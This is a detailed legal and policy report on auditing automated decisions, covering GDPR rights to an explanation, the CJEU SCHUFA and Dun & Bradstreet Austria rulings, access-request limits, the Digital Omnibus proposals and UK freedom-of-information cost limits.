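Cursor's *State Commission* reports that a Dutch state commission, citing DUO, has recommended that public services stop using data-driven profiling. That would remove the profile, but if DUO had dropped the score and left staff to pick students under the same instructions, much of the disparity might have remained. It would have come from the staff's selections, the part of the process that the auditors found hardest to explain.

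### When someone else controls the data

DUO struggled to supply the data even though it wanted the audit. Many outside auditors get only what the audited organisation is willing to release. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated how this affects audit results. They built one model that predicted reoffending and another that predicted healthcare coverage, then estimated gaps between groups under three kinds of access: summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without them.

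Measuring disparities is one of the simplest jobs in auditing, but Zaccour and colleagues found that cutting down or anonymising individual records could greatly increase the errors in those measurements. An auditor might obtain the data, pay for the analysis and still get the wrong answer. The researchers also warn that an organisation can look cooperative by handing over poor data that hides a disparity.

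Privacy is a legitimate reason to limit what auditors see, and sometimes the best response is to give them totals instead of individual records. A common safeguard is to add a little random noise to the data, and Zaccour and colleagues note that this does little harm to totals because no one person's record changes them much. The Dutch statistics office similarly supplied figures for 1,401 groups, rounded to the nearest ten, which were enough to measure the disparity at each stage. But an auditor with a new question has to request new totals.

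Some social media companies charge outside researchers for data. In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2025) compared the data these researchers could get from X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta in 2018 and 2024. X ended free access in 2023 and now charges researchers $100 a month for 10,000 posts or $5,000 a month for two million. A researcher who needed 51,200 posts could pay $5,000 to collect them within a month or $600 to collect them over six months. Reddit charges about $12,000 a year. Meta's research library is free, but applicants need approval and must belong to a suitable institution.

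Burnat and Davidson argue that the companies' motives are economic, since they cite privacy when they restrict researchers but share data extensively with commercial partners. The prices give this some support, although businesses also pay a lot for X's data, about $42,000 a month for the full stream. Companies may have good commercial reasons to charge, but X's posts did not become harder to analyse in 2023, so researchers' higher bills since then aren't evidence that the platform's algorithms are inherently expensive to audit.

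## What explanation of an automated decision does the GDPR promise, and why can it take years to get?

People who can't afford an audit can use an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR to ask for an explanation. The first copy of their data is free, and the organisation must provide the explanation at its own expense unless the request is excessive. This ought to lower the cost barrier a lot, because the organisation already has the model and the records that an outsider would have to pay to examine.

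The right to ask how a decision was made depends on Article 22. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats this as a ban with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

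Under Article 15(1)(h), the organisation must say whether it makes such decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". The woman whom the council refused help with her rent needs this information to contest her score of 0.38, since otherwise she can only say that she disagrees with it. (The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in 2025, so the details for a British council now differ.)

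### Can a score be a decision?

Often one company calculates a credit score and another uses it to turn a customer away. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay and sells the estimates to banks. After a bank refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether Article 22(1) covers an agency that supplies a score to someone else.

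In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the CJEU held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the agency could explain the score but would have no duty to, and the bank can't explain a score that it bought. Blasek (2025) traces how a refused customer can go to both companies and get an explanation from neither. The judgment closes this gap only if the bank did rely heavily on the score, and the evidence of that is in the bank's files.

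### The €10 phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit check had rated her too likely not to pay. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit agency that ran the check, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to explain the logic behind it. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect and owed her no further information.

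| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2019 | The Federal Administrative Court rules for CK and gives the agency two weeks |
| 13 January 2020 | The City of Vienna, which has to enforce the ruling, refuses |
| 3 February 2022 | An expert reports to the Vienna Administrative Court on what the agency must disclose |
| 11 February 2022 | The Vienna court refers the case to the CJEU |
| 8 December 2022 | The CJEU suspends the case to wait for SCHUFA |
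| 14 February 2024 | The CJEU resumes it |
| 27 February 2025 | The CJEU gives judgment |

The agency gave CK no further information after the 2019 ruling, but the city refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had already told her enough. According to Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna court that heard her appeal, the city had no power to reconsider a final judgment and should have specified what the agency had to do and set a daily penalty until the agency did it.

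The federal court had ordered the agency to provide "meaningful information" or give adequate reasons why it couldn't, but a non-expert could not tell from this which facts and figures CK should receive. The Vienna court appointed a university professor to work it out. The professor said CK should receive at least the personal data that had gone into her score, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value (an age band, for example).

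The professor also wanted a way to check that all this was true, because the agency's earlier answers looked wrong. The agency had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally and that her credit standing was very good, but the phone company had rejected her based on the agency's own rating. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his opinion as the CJEU's advocate general, Richard de la Tour (2024) calls this a manifest contradiction.

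Five years and four months passed between the federal ruling and the CJEU's judgment. The case spent almost three of those years in Luxembourg, including 14 months waiting for SCHUFA. Another two years passed between the city's refusal and the expert's report. No daily penalty accrued during this time because nobody had issued the enforcement order that would have set one. In Luxembourg, CK had one lawyer and the agency had four. If an expert charges €400 an hour, the rate the European Commission's impact study assumed for testing AI systems, one hour costs as much as 40 months of the phone contract.

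### What has to be in the explanation?

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because the word appears only in a recital, one of the introductory notes that help courts interpret the articles. The CJEU settled this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where paragraph 57 recognises "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced. Paragraph 58 requires the organisation to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data.

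The organisation should find a simple way to convey the reasons or criteria behind the decision, but it doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. Under paragraph 59, neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either.

Paragraph 61 matters most for audit cost. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used, and complex operations do not excuse the organisation from explaining. So a council that says "the model is too complicated" has not answered the request. But the required answer can be short. In paragraph 62, the CJEU suggests it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

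The council could do this cheaply if it had kept the version of the model that scored the woman. It might tell her that with £150 a month less income she would have scored 0.52 and passed, which would be useful, particularly if her payslip included a one-off payment. But the council chooses which change to report. If the model used ten yes-or-no facts, there would be 1,023 ways to alter her application, and several might let her pass. The council could therefore avoid discussing postcodes by telling her, truthfully, about income.

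Two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority told the trade body for credit agencies that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The explanation has to address the individual case, and an agency that fails to give one can be fined.

### Who can check that the explanation is true?

CK can check some things herself, such as whether the agency has an old address for her, because her general right of access covers the data. But she can't tell whether the agency really used the logic it describes. The Vienna court had asked whether an explanation must contain enough information for the person to verify it, arguing that otherwise organisations could give false answers without being caught and the right would be empty. The CJEU replied that the agency must explain the rules "actually applied" and any difference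 between its real profile of CK and the one it had described to her. But it did not give her a right to the material she would need to check the explanation.

The professor's plan for a proper check amounts to an audit. The agency would list at least 100 people it had scored by the same method within six months before or after CK's score, and show the full calculation for each. The court could set a smaller number, but no fewer than 25. The agency would also say who had ordered each score and when, which would make invented cases easier to spot. If the results did not fit the formula, an expert would get access to the agency's systems.

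The more cases the court checks, the more likely it is to find an error. Suppose the formula the agency disclosed gives the wrong score for one customer in ten. If the court picks 25 cases at random, the chance that at least one exposes the error is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. If the formula is wrong for only one customer in fifty, the chance falls to 40%, and the court would need 100 cases to raise it to 87%. Checking 25 cases could therefore catch an agency that made up its formula, but it might well miss a special rule that affects few people.

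The comparison cases contain other people's data, and the agency says that the formula is a trade secret. The CJEU held that an organisation that objects on either ground must hand the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. This was probably a significant change, because the Vienna court had observed that organisations normally cited trade secrets and gave such requests a rudimentary answer or none.

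Even so, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out, consumers have no right to get the protected information directly. The authority or court has to examine it for them, which requires staff with the time and skill to do it. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, expected a tight budget and extra duties in 2026. If it asks for the formula and reads it without testing any cases, the credit agency has complied, but CK still doesn't know whether the explanation is true.

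### What happened next in Austria

The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, as its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes, so CK's case went back to Vienna. No ruling in the case seems to have been published since then. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports on a similar case that did end in a ruling, over a December 2018 complaint against an unnamed credit agency. The agency is probably the one in CK's case, since both cases involve an agency that went through a merger on the same day in 2021.

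In that case the data protection authority missed its six-month deadline, and the complaint moved to the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht). In July 2024 the court suspended the case to wait for the CJEU's judgment in CK's case. It ruled in May 2025, almost six and a half years after the complaint. The agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed to have no specific scores for the complainant. According to PPC Land, two scores came to light during the proceedings, and both indicated very good creditworthiness. The agency had also ignored the court's repeated requests to submit its alleged trade secrets for review. The court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

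Some complaints are decided faster. In August 2024 the privacy organisation noyb complained on behalf of a man whom an energy supplier had automatically rejected because of a score from another agency, KSV1870. Thirteen months later, noyb (2025) reports, the authority ordered both companies to explain their decisions and barred KSV1870 from running automated credit checks on him without his consent. The decision was not final, and noyb expected the companies to appeal.

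Other people have lost because they could not show that a score had led to a particular decision. In April 2021 a customer asked an Austrian credit agency for his data. A mail-order company had looked up his score two years earlier, and could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments if a score was bad. The authority and the Federal Administrative Court both held that the agency owed him an explanation. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned the ruling because the lower court had not established that the company actually made such a decision about him (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). After more than five years he still had no right to an explanation, and the court ordered the state to pay the agency €1,446.40 towards its costs.

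This rule makes some sense, since a person who has not been refused anything has no decision to contest. But the customer has to find out what a mail-order company's computer did in 2019, and the company may no longer have the records. German courts have disagreed about who should have to prove what happened. OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025) put the burden of proof on the person affected. The appeal court did not require the credit agency to supply the missing information, because the agency can't see how its clients make decisions either. LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) was more generous to the customer, presuming that a client who pays for a score bases its decision on it. The Bayreuth approach seems fairer, because the agency can ask its client what happened much more easily than a rejected customer can.

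The Supreme Administrative Court has also limited what people can get through the ordinary right of access. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* covers another June 2026 ruling, in which the court held that the general economic statistics in a scoring model are not in themselves personal data. A customer who wants to know how those statistics affected a score will probably have to rely on the right to an explanation, which requires proving that there was a decision.

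Organisations may also lose little by answering late. In *RS Vwgh 2025/12/17 Ro 2023/04/0029* (2025), the Verwaltungsgerichtshof confirmed that an answer given during the proceedings can make an appeal pointless, even when the data protection authority brought it. The court could not simply drop that case because the authority objected that the new answer was still incomplete. But a case could end if a customer accepted a late answer because they were tired of litigating.

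Some companies now explain more before anyone complains. Magenta's *Erklärung über die involvierte Logik in der Bonitätsprüfung bei T-Mobile Austria GmbH* (2026) is a two-page notice about how the mobile operator checks customers' credit. Magenta acknowledges that it makes automated decisions under Article 22, and offers human review of any refusal. It buys scores from the credit agency CRIF. One of these, for private customers, ranges from 250 to 700 and reflects age, sex, name and address as well as payment history, but not income. A separate machine-learning model uses the same personal details and the scores to estimate how likely the customer is to default.

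This notice is a real improvement on telling CK that the agency had given some data equal weight. A rejected applicant can learn from it that moving house may change her score, but not whether her address led to the rejection or how much better her score would have to be. Magenta says that CRIF's exact calculation is a trade secret and refers customers to CRIF for the data behind it. The notice is general, so an applicant who wants the explanation of her own case that the CJEU described still has to request it.

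### How much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22?

The word "solely" in Article 22 gives deployers an easy way to avoid it. Suppose the council has an official open each application, look at the score and click "reject" if it is below 0.5, which takes a few seconds per case. The council can then say that a person made the decision. If that is right, the woman loses the special safeguards of Article 22 and, on the Austrian courts' reading, her right to the logic under Article 15(1)(h). The SCHUFA judgment may not help her, because it concerned a score that one company sold to another, whereas the council runs the model itself.

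Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. An outsider can't see whether that happened, but the council could produce fairly good evidence from its own records, such as how long officials kept each case open and how often they departed from the score. If an official reviewed 200 cases in a seven-hour day, they spent about two minutes on each. If officials never departed from the score, it is hard to believe that they were deciding anything.

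Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought this question to court in the Netherlands. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud, and said that staff in its risk team had reviewed the cases first. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, which left the drivers without the protection of Article 22. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the decision, finding that Uber had not shown that its staff had any real influence on the outcome and that their role was little more than symbolic. In the parallel case, it ordered Ola to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. Both companies had argued that they could withhold information to protect trade secrets, but the court found that refusing on that ground was disproportionate given the effect on the drivers.

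The Dutch orders also came with penalties for non-compliance. In October 2023, six months after the appeal ruling, the district court found that Uber had still not given two drivers the full explanation and owed €584,000 in penalties, which grew by €4,000 a day. CK had waited more than five years after her own ruling, and no penalty had ever started to run. Penalties make delay expensive for the organisation that causes it, though they can't ensure that its explanation is true. The drivers also had the backing of a trade union and of Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers obtain their data, whereas most people who are refused a phone contract have no such support.

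Requiring a human with real power to change the outcome does not guarantee a fair or explainable decision. It is doubtful that Article 22 would have helped the students investigated by the Dutch student-finance agency, because a person had picked them from the list. Yet those choices were the hardest part of the process to explain.

The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, and the Datenschutzbehörde's *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) predicts at least two to three years of negotiations.

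### Does the AI Act fill the gap?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which applies even when a decision is not solely automated. An official's click would therefore not be enough to defeat a claim like the woman's. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, and the management of workers.

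The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it supplements the GDPR. It covers AI systems as the Act defines them, which may exclude a simple points table that people wrote by hand. The deployer must give the explanation, but the provider may hold the information needed for it. Article 86 does not entitle the person to the formula or to comparison cases, so checking the explanation would be about as hard as it was for CK.

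On the Act's original timetable, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is less certain. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter and would keep its date under that proposal, but a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Enforcement was also behind schedule in some countries. Austria had still not named the bodies that would supervise the market for AI systems, according to a report its data protection authority published in 2026.

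## Can a company refuse an access request because answering is too much work?

When the woman asks how the council's model scored her, the council might reply that a proper answer would take an official several weeks, rather than cite trade secrets. In the EU, the workload is not a lawful reason to refuse an access request, though it can be a reason to answer more slowly. UK law is more lenient because it limits how hard an organisation has to look.

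### How much work does the GDPR expect?

Under Article 12(3) of the GDPR, an organisation must respond to an access request without undue delay and within a month. It can take two further months if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary, but it must tell the person within the first month and explain why. The extension gives the organisation three months at most, which is enough for an answer that takes several weeks to prepare.

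Article 12(5) requires an organisation to answer free of charge unless a person's requests are "manifestly unfounded or excessive, in particular because of their repetitive character". In that case the organisation may either charge a reasonable fee based on its administrative costs or refuse to act. It has to prove that the request is unfounded or excessive. If it refuses, it must give its reasons within a month and tell the person that they can complain to the supervisory authority or go to court.

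The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's supervisory authorities, says in its Guidelines 01/2022 on the right of access that a request isn't excessive just because it takes a great deal of time and work to answer. In the Board's view, the right comes "without any general reservation to proportionality" as regards the organisation's effort, so even 200 hours of work wouldn't make a request excessive on its own. The Board says an organisation can cite the amount of data or the need to black out other people's details to justify extra time, but a large company can't extend every deadline just because it gets many requests.

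The guidelines do not bind courts, but courts have reached similar conclusions. In October 2023 the CJEU ruled in the case of a German patient who suspected malpractice and wanted a free copy of their dental records. German law let the dentist charge for the copy. The court held that a country cannot protect dentists' economic interests by making patients pay for a first copy, and that patients need not say why they want it. In January 2025 Germany's Federal Fiscal Court held that a tax office could not refuse access by arguing that the work would be disproportionate.

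An organisation that holds a lot of data about someone can ask them which part they want. If they still want everything, the Board expects the organisation to provide it. The woman is asking about a single decision, so there is little to narrow down.

The right of access has limits that don't depend on cost, though. It covers her data and an explanation of the decision, which the CJEU says can be short. It doesn't oblige the council to test whether its model treats ethnic minorities fairly. If she asks for approval rates by ethnicity, the council can decline because those figures are not her personal data.

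### Where "disproportionate effort" is a defence

Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people the right to access their data, has no exception for "disproportionate effort", though organisations sometimes refuse requests on that ground. The phrase comes from other duties in the GDPR. Under Article 14, an organisation that obtains people's data from somewhere else has to notify them, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The exception makes sense there because the duty covers everyone in the database. A credit agency that bought data on five million people would spend €5 million on letters at €1 each. An access request involves only the person who made it. Similar exceptions apply when an organisation has to pass on corrections to others who received the data, or tell people individually about a data breach.

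Even under Article 14, high costs do not always excuse an organisation from notifying people. In 2019 Poland's data protection authority fined Bisnode, a company that sells business information, about €220,000 for failing to notify some six million people whose details it had taken from public registers. Bisnode argued that registered letters would cost about €8 million. The authority replied that the law did not require registered post. A Warsaw court later annulled part of the decision.

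### The newsletter subscriber

The GDPR does not define "manifestly unfounded" or "excessive", which left some organisations unsure whether they could ever refuse a first request (Privacy World, *European court rules on when first access requests may be excessive*, 2026). The CJEU settled the question in March 2026 in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24*, known as Brillen Rottler.

A man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and sent the company an access request 13 days later. The company refused, citing reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters suggesting he did this to many companies and then claimed compensation. He said his request was legitimate and demanded at least €1,000 for the harm the refusal caused. The local court in Arnsberg asked the CJEU whether a first request could be excessive.

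The CJEU held that even a single access request can be excessive, since repetition is only one example of excess. A request qualifies if the person made it to create the conditions for a compensation claim, with no interest in learning how the organisation used their data or whether this was lawful. The company has to prove this "abusive" intention from all the circumstances, including whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon they asked for access and how they behaved. A record of many requests followed by claims can count as evidence.

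This test did not depend on workload. The optician could presumably have looked up a newsletter subscription in a few minutes, yet it may have been entitled to refuse. A request that takes months to answer is still valid if the person honestly wants to check what happened to their data. The CJEU had already taken a similar approach in January 2025, in a case about someone who sent Austria's data protection authority 77 complaints in about 20 months. The court held that the authority could not refuse to deal with complaints because of their number alone, and had to show that the person had an abusive intention.

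The woman's request would easily pass the Brillen Rottler test for excessive requests. She had to give the council her data to apply for rent support, and she asked for an explanation because it turned her down. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, notes that the CJEU said "excessive" must be read narrowly and set a high threshold for it. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises companies, warns them not to treat the judgment as permission to refuse requests that are merely inconvenient.

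The judgment also makes manufactured claims less profitable. People can get compensation for a breach of the right of access, including for uncertainty about whether an organisation was using their data, but they must show that they actually suffered the harm they claim. They get nothing if their own conduct was the main cause of that harm.

### The UK limits the search

In the UK, the cost of searching for information can reduce what a person gets. In 2017 the Court of Appeal decided a case brought by Cécile Deer, an academic in a long dispute with the University of Oxford. During the litigation, the university reviewed more than 500,000 emails and other documents and gave her 33 further documents. The review cost £116,116, or about 23p for each item reviewed and £3,500 for each document disclosed. The court held that an organisation only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search,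 and did not order the university to do more.

An organisation can't rely on this limit just by saying the search would be expensive. Earlier in 2017 the Court of Appeal had ruled against Taylor Wessing, a law firm that resisted requests from a family in dispute with its client. The law then in force excused organisations from supplying a copy if doing so would take disproportionate effort. The court held that the firm had to show what it had done to find the data and why going further would be disproportionate, which it had not done.

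The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the limit into legislation. Under a new Article 15(1A) of the UK GDPR, people are entitled only to what the organisation can provide after "a reasonable and proportionate search". Parliament backdated the rule to 1 January 2024. The Act also lets organisations pause the response deadline while they wait for clarification they reasonably need.

An earlier bill would have let organisations refuse "vexatious or excessive" requests and consider their own resources when deciding whether a request qualified. The bill lapsed when the 2024 election was called, and the 2025 Act kept the refusal test of "manifestly unfounded or excessive". A British council can therefore use cost to limit its search, but it must still hand over whatever a reasonable search finds.

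The limit suits a request like Deer's, where somebody has to read thousands of emails to find the ones about the person. It should matter much less for an automated decision. If the council has kept decision logs, it can find the woman's application, her score and the model version in minutes. Most of the work is in explaining the score rather than searching for records.

The new rule covers the "other information" listed in Article 15, which includes the logic of an automated decision. The council might therefore argue that getting design documents from its software company goes beyond a reasonable search. That argument would be stronger if the council had tried to secure access to them when it signed the contract. Otherwise the rule would reward poor record-keeping, since less searching is proportionate when an organisation makes its records harder to search.

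### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that the Commission expects the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 but did not carry out a full impact assessment.

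The Commission's version of Article 12(5) would let an organisation refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abused the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The organisation would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the request was excessive. Under an accompanying recital, "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" should count as excessive. This comes closer than anything in the current GDPR to making workload a ground for refusal, because broad requests usually take the most work to answer.

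Businesses have a fair complaint about some requests. DLA Piper describes organisations that receive many requests, some of which look like systematic attempts to obtain compensation. People in a lawsuit can also use access requests to obtain evidence outside the court's disclosure rules, which normally limit what each side can demand. A small employer asked for every email about a former employee may settle a weak claim because settling is cheaper than reading the emails.

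But someone with a good claim may send exactly the same request. The dental patient wanted evidence of malpractice, which is a purpose other than data protection. Noyb objected that if a worker requested a record of their hours to claim unpaid wages, the employer could dismiss the request as abusive. *Beyond Simplification*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the change would weaken a central means of uncovering discrimination and unlawful profiling. EDRi also expects the Omnibus as a whole to benefit companies with extensive data operations more than the small businesses it is meant to help.

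In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, which Turki reported in November 2026, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined how four real workplace disputes might have gone under the proposed amendments. All four had ended in enforcement or a successful legal claim. In one, six Uber drivers had sought their data and information about how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Under the amendments, Uber could have argued that the drivers were really collecting evidence for an employment dispute. The drivers might then have had to narrow their requests, challenge refusals or pay for legal help to get information that Uber already held.

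This is a prediction by researchers at a trade union institute, and a court might have ruled for the drivers anyway. But the mechanism is plausible, because the Commission's wording would let companies dispute a requester's motive before anyone looks at the data. Companies can already refuse requests from people who manufacture claims under Brillen Rottler, so the Commission's addition would mostly affect people who have a real dispute.

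The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member state governments' position, replaces the Commission's phrase "purposes other than the protection of their data" with an "abusive intention" that the organisation can demonstrate, which is close to the CJEU's test. The examples of abuse include provoking an infringement to claim compensation and offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit.

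Two of the draft's other examples are less clear. One is using a right intending to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and the other is deliberately trying to burden public authorities. If 500 tenants used a campaign group's template to ask the council for their scores, the council might say they were trying to overwhelm it. It would still have to prove this, and the tenants could reply that they only wanted to know why the council had turned them down.

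The Omnibus would also affect whether an organisation may automate a decision. The GDPR allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, and a person can currently argue that it was unnecessary because a human could have decided just as effectively. Under the Commission's version of Article 22, the availability of a human would not be enough to show that automation was unnecessary. This would make it easier for an organisation to defend automating decisions to save money on staff. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text because it seemed to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The June draft restored the wording about a person's "right not to be subject to" such decisions, but its recital said that the possibility of a human decision does not prevent automation.

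The governments took several attempts to agree. National ambassadors failed to adopt a compromise on 7 October, then agreed on a 179-page position, document 14756/26, on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Its details may differ from those of the June draft. A late change requires the Commission to report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

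Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a June draft from two parliamentary committees that largely preserved the safeguards for people's rights and automated decisions. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments. According to Rijo, noyb counted 248 from the centre-right European People's Party that it thinks would weaken privacy. For now, the existing Article 12(5) and the Brillen Rottler test apply.

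### Which excuses would survive a complaint?

The table shows how some likely replies from the council would fare if the woman challenged them.

| The council's reply | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| "This is complex, so we need longer." | Lawful for up to two extra months, with reasons | The same, and the clock can stop while the council waits for clarification |
| "It would take too many staff hours." | Not a ground for refusal | Can limit the search, if the council can justify the limit |
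| "You only want evidence for an appeal." | Not a ground for refusal | Not by itself a ground for refusal |
| "You keep sending us the same request." | Lawful if the council proves the requests are excessive | The same |
| "Our supplier would charge us to find out." | Not a ground for refusal | Doubtful, especially if the council agreed to a contract that allows this |

Organisations may still refuse requests for invalid reasons. In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board reported on how 1,185 organisations handled access requests, as examined by 32 supervisory authorities. Two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance between average and high. These ratings may be too generous, since much of the information came from the organisations' own answers to a questionnaire. Problems included interpreting the limits on access too broadly and lacking written procedures. Larger organisations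 and those with more requests tended to comply better, which suggests that preparation matters more than the number of requests.

Refusing can save money even when it is unlawful. Suppose 100 people a year send the council a request and a proper answer costs €500 in staff time, or €50,000 in total. If the council refuses them all and only five people pursue the matter, at €2,000 for each dispute plus €500 for the eventual answer, it spends €12,500 and saves €37,500. It would lose money only if more than 20 people persisted. These figures are invented. A penalty like the €4,000 a day that a Dutch court imposed on Uber would cancel the saving in ten days.

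## How do freedom-of-information cost limits block questions about government algorithms?

The woman could use the UK's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* to ask for her council's approval rates by ethnicity, which an access request would not get her. The Act gives anyone a right to information that a public authority has recorded, but it also sets a fixed limit on the work an authority has to do, whatever the question.

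### How much work does the Act require?

Section 12 lets an authority refuse a request if it estimates that answering would cost more than the "appropriate limit". Regulations from 2004 set the limit at £600 for central government and £450 for councils and most other public bodies. They value staff time at £25 an hour, so the limit is 24 hours of work for a ministry and 18 for a council.

Four tasks count towards the cost limit: finding out whether the authority holds the information, locating it, retrieving it, and extracting it from the documents that contain it. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, tells authorities not to count time spent deciding whether information is exempt or blacking it out (*Requests where the cost of compliance exceeds the appropriate limit (section 12)*, 2023). Authorities have to count contractors' time at £25 an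 hour too. If the council's software company charged £150 an hour to look for old test results, the council could count only £25 of each hour's charge.

A tribunal ruled in 2007 that the estimate has to be "sensible, realistic and supported by cogent evidence". It depends on how the authority actually keeps its records. Suppose the council made 3,000 decisions last year. If one table holds each result and the applicant's ethnicity, an official could produce the approval rates in an hour. If ethnicity appears only on scanned forms, the job would take 250 hours at five minutes a form. To stay within the limit, the official would have to read each form in about 22 seconds.

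The council could then refuse, even if it should have kept better records. In a 2017 case about animal experiments, a university had not kept its licences in one place as the law required. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, still based the cost estimate on the records as they were. A judge said the following year that the answer might be different if an authority had deliberately scattered its records so that it could always cite section 12, but a requester would struggle to prove that intent.

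Many of the Act's other grounds for refusal require the authority to weigh the public interest in disclosure. Section 12 has no such test, as the First-tier Tribunal's *Sajad Hussain v The Information Commissioner* (2026) confirms. A question about a model that scores millions of claimants therefore has the same 24-hour limit as a question about a minor administrative matter.

An authority can refuse all of a request that goes over the cost limit. The ICO discourages authorities from handing over whatever they find first, because the requester might prefer that they use the time to look for something else. Section 16 requires authorities to give reasonable advice on narrowing the request. Splitting it up doesn't help much, because an authority can add together the costs of similar requests sent within 60 working days by one person or by several people in a campaign.

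### The Universal Credit letters

In recent years the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) moved people from several older benefits to a single one, Universal Credit, sending them "migration notices" in stages. In October 2024 a man named Lotz asked what formula and exact criteria determined who got a notice and when, who decided on the criteria, and whether the choice was random.

The First-tier Tribunal's *Lotz v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) describes the next 21 months. The DWP first sent Lotz links to published material. He complained to the ICO that this material gave timetables for groups of claimants but not the method for choosing individuals. The DWP then obtained some further details from the tax authority, HMRC, and said it held nothing else. The ICO accepted this in May 2025. Lotz appealed to the Tribunal, which reviews the ICO's decisions. He represented himself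 at a hearing in April 2026 that neither the DWP nor the ICO attended.

At his request, the tribunal put further questions to the DWP. It asked about the code or instructions that produced the list of claimants, who wrote them and what brief they had. It also asked about the criteria for each week's selection and who had devised them. The DWP's answers showed that it did hold such information, spread across several systems belonging to three teams. They also showed how long the search was taking:

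| Task | Hours | Running total at £25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Working out which teams and systems to search | 4 | £100 |
| Finding more than 100 related entries in project-tracking software | 14 | £450 |
| Locating and reviewing three likely documents | 4.5 | £562.50 |
| Extracting and collating information for the answers | 4 | £662.50 |
| Identifying and extracting the code (estimate) | 70 | £2,412.50 |

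The DWP had spent 26.5 hours before it looked at the code, and the full job would have taken four times the limit. The tribunal allowed Lotz's appeal because the ICO had been wrong to find that the DWP held no further information. But it ruled that section 12 excused the DWP from providing that information, so it ordered no disclosure. The answer would have been of little practical use to claimants by then, because the DWP had finished the migration seven months earlier, in December 2025.

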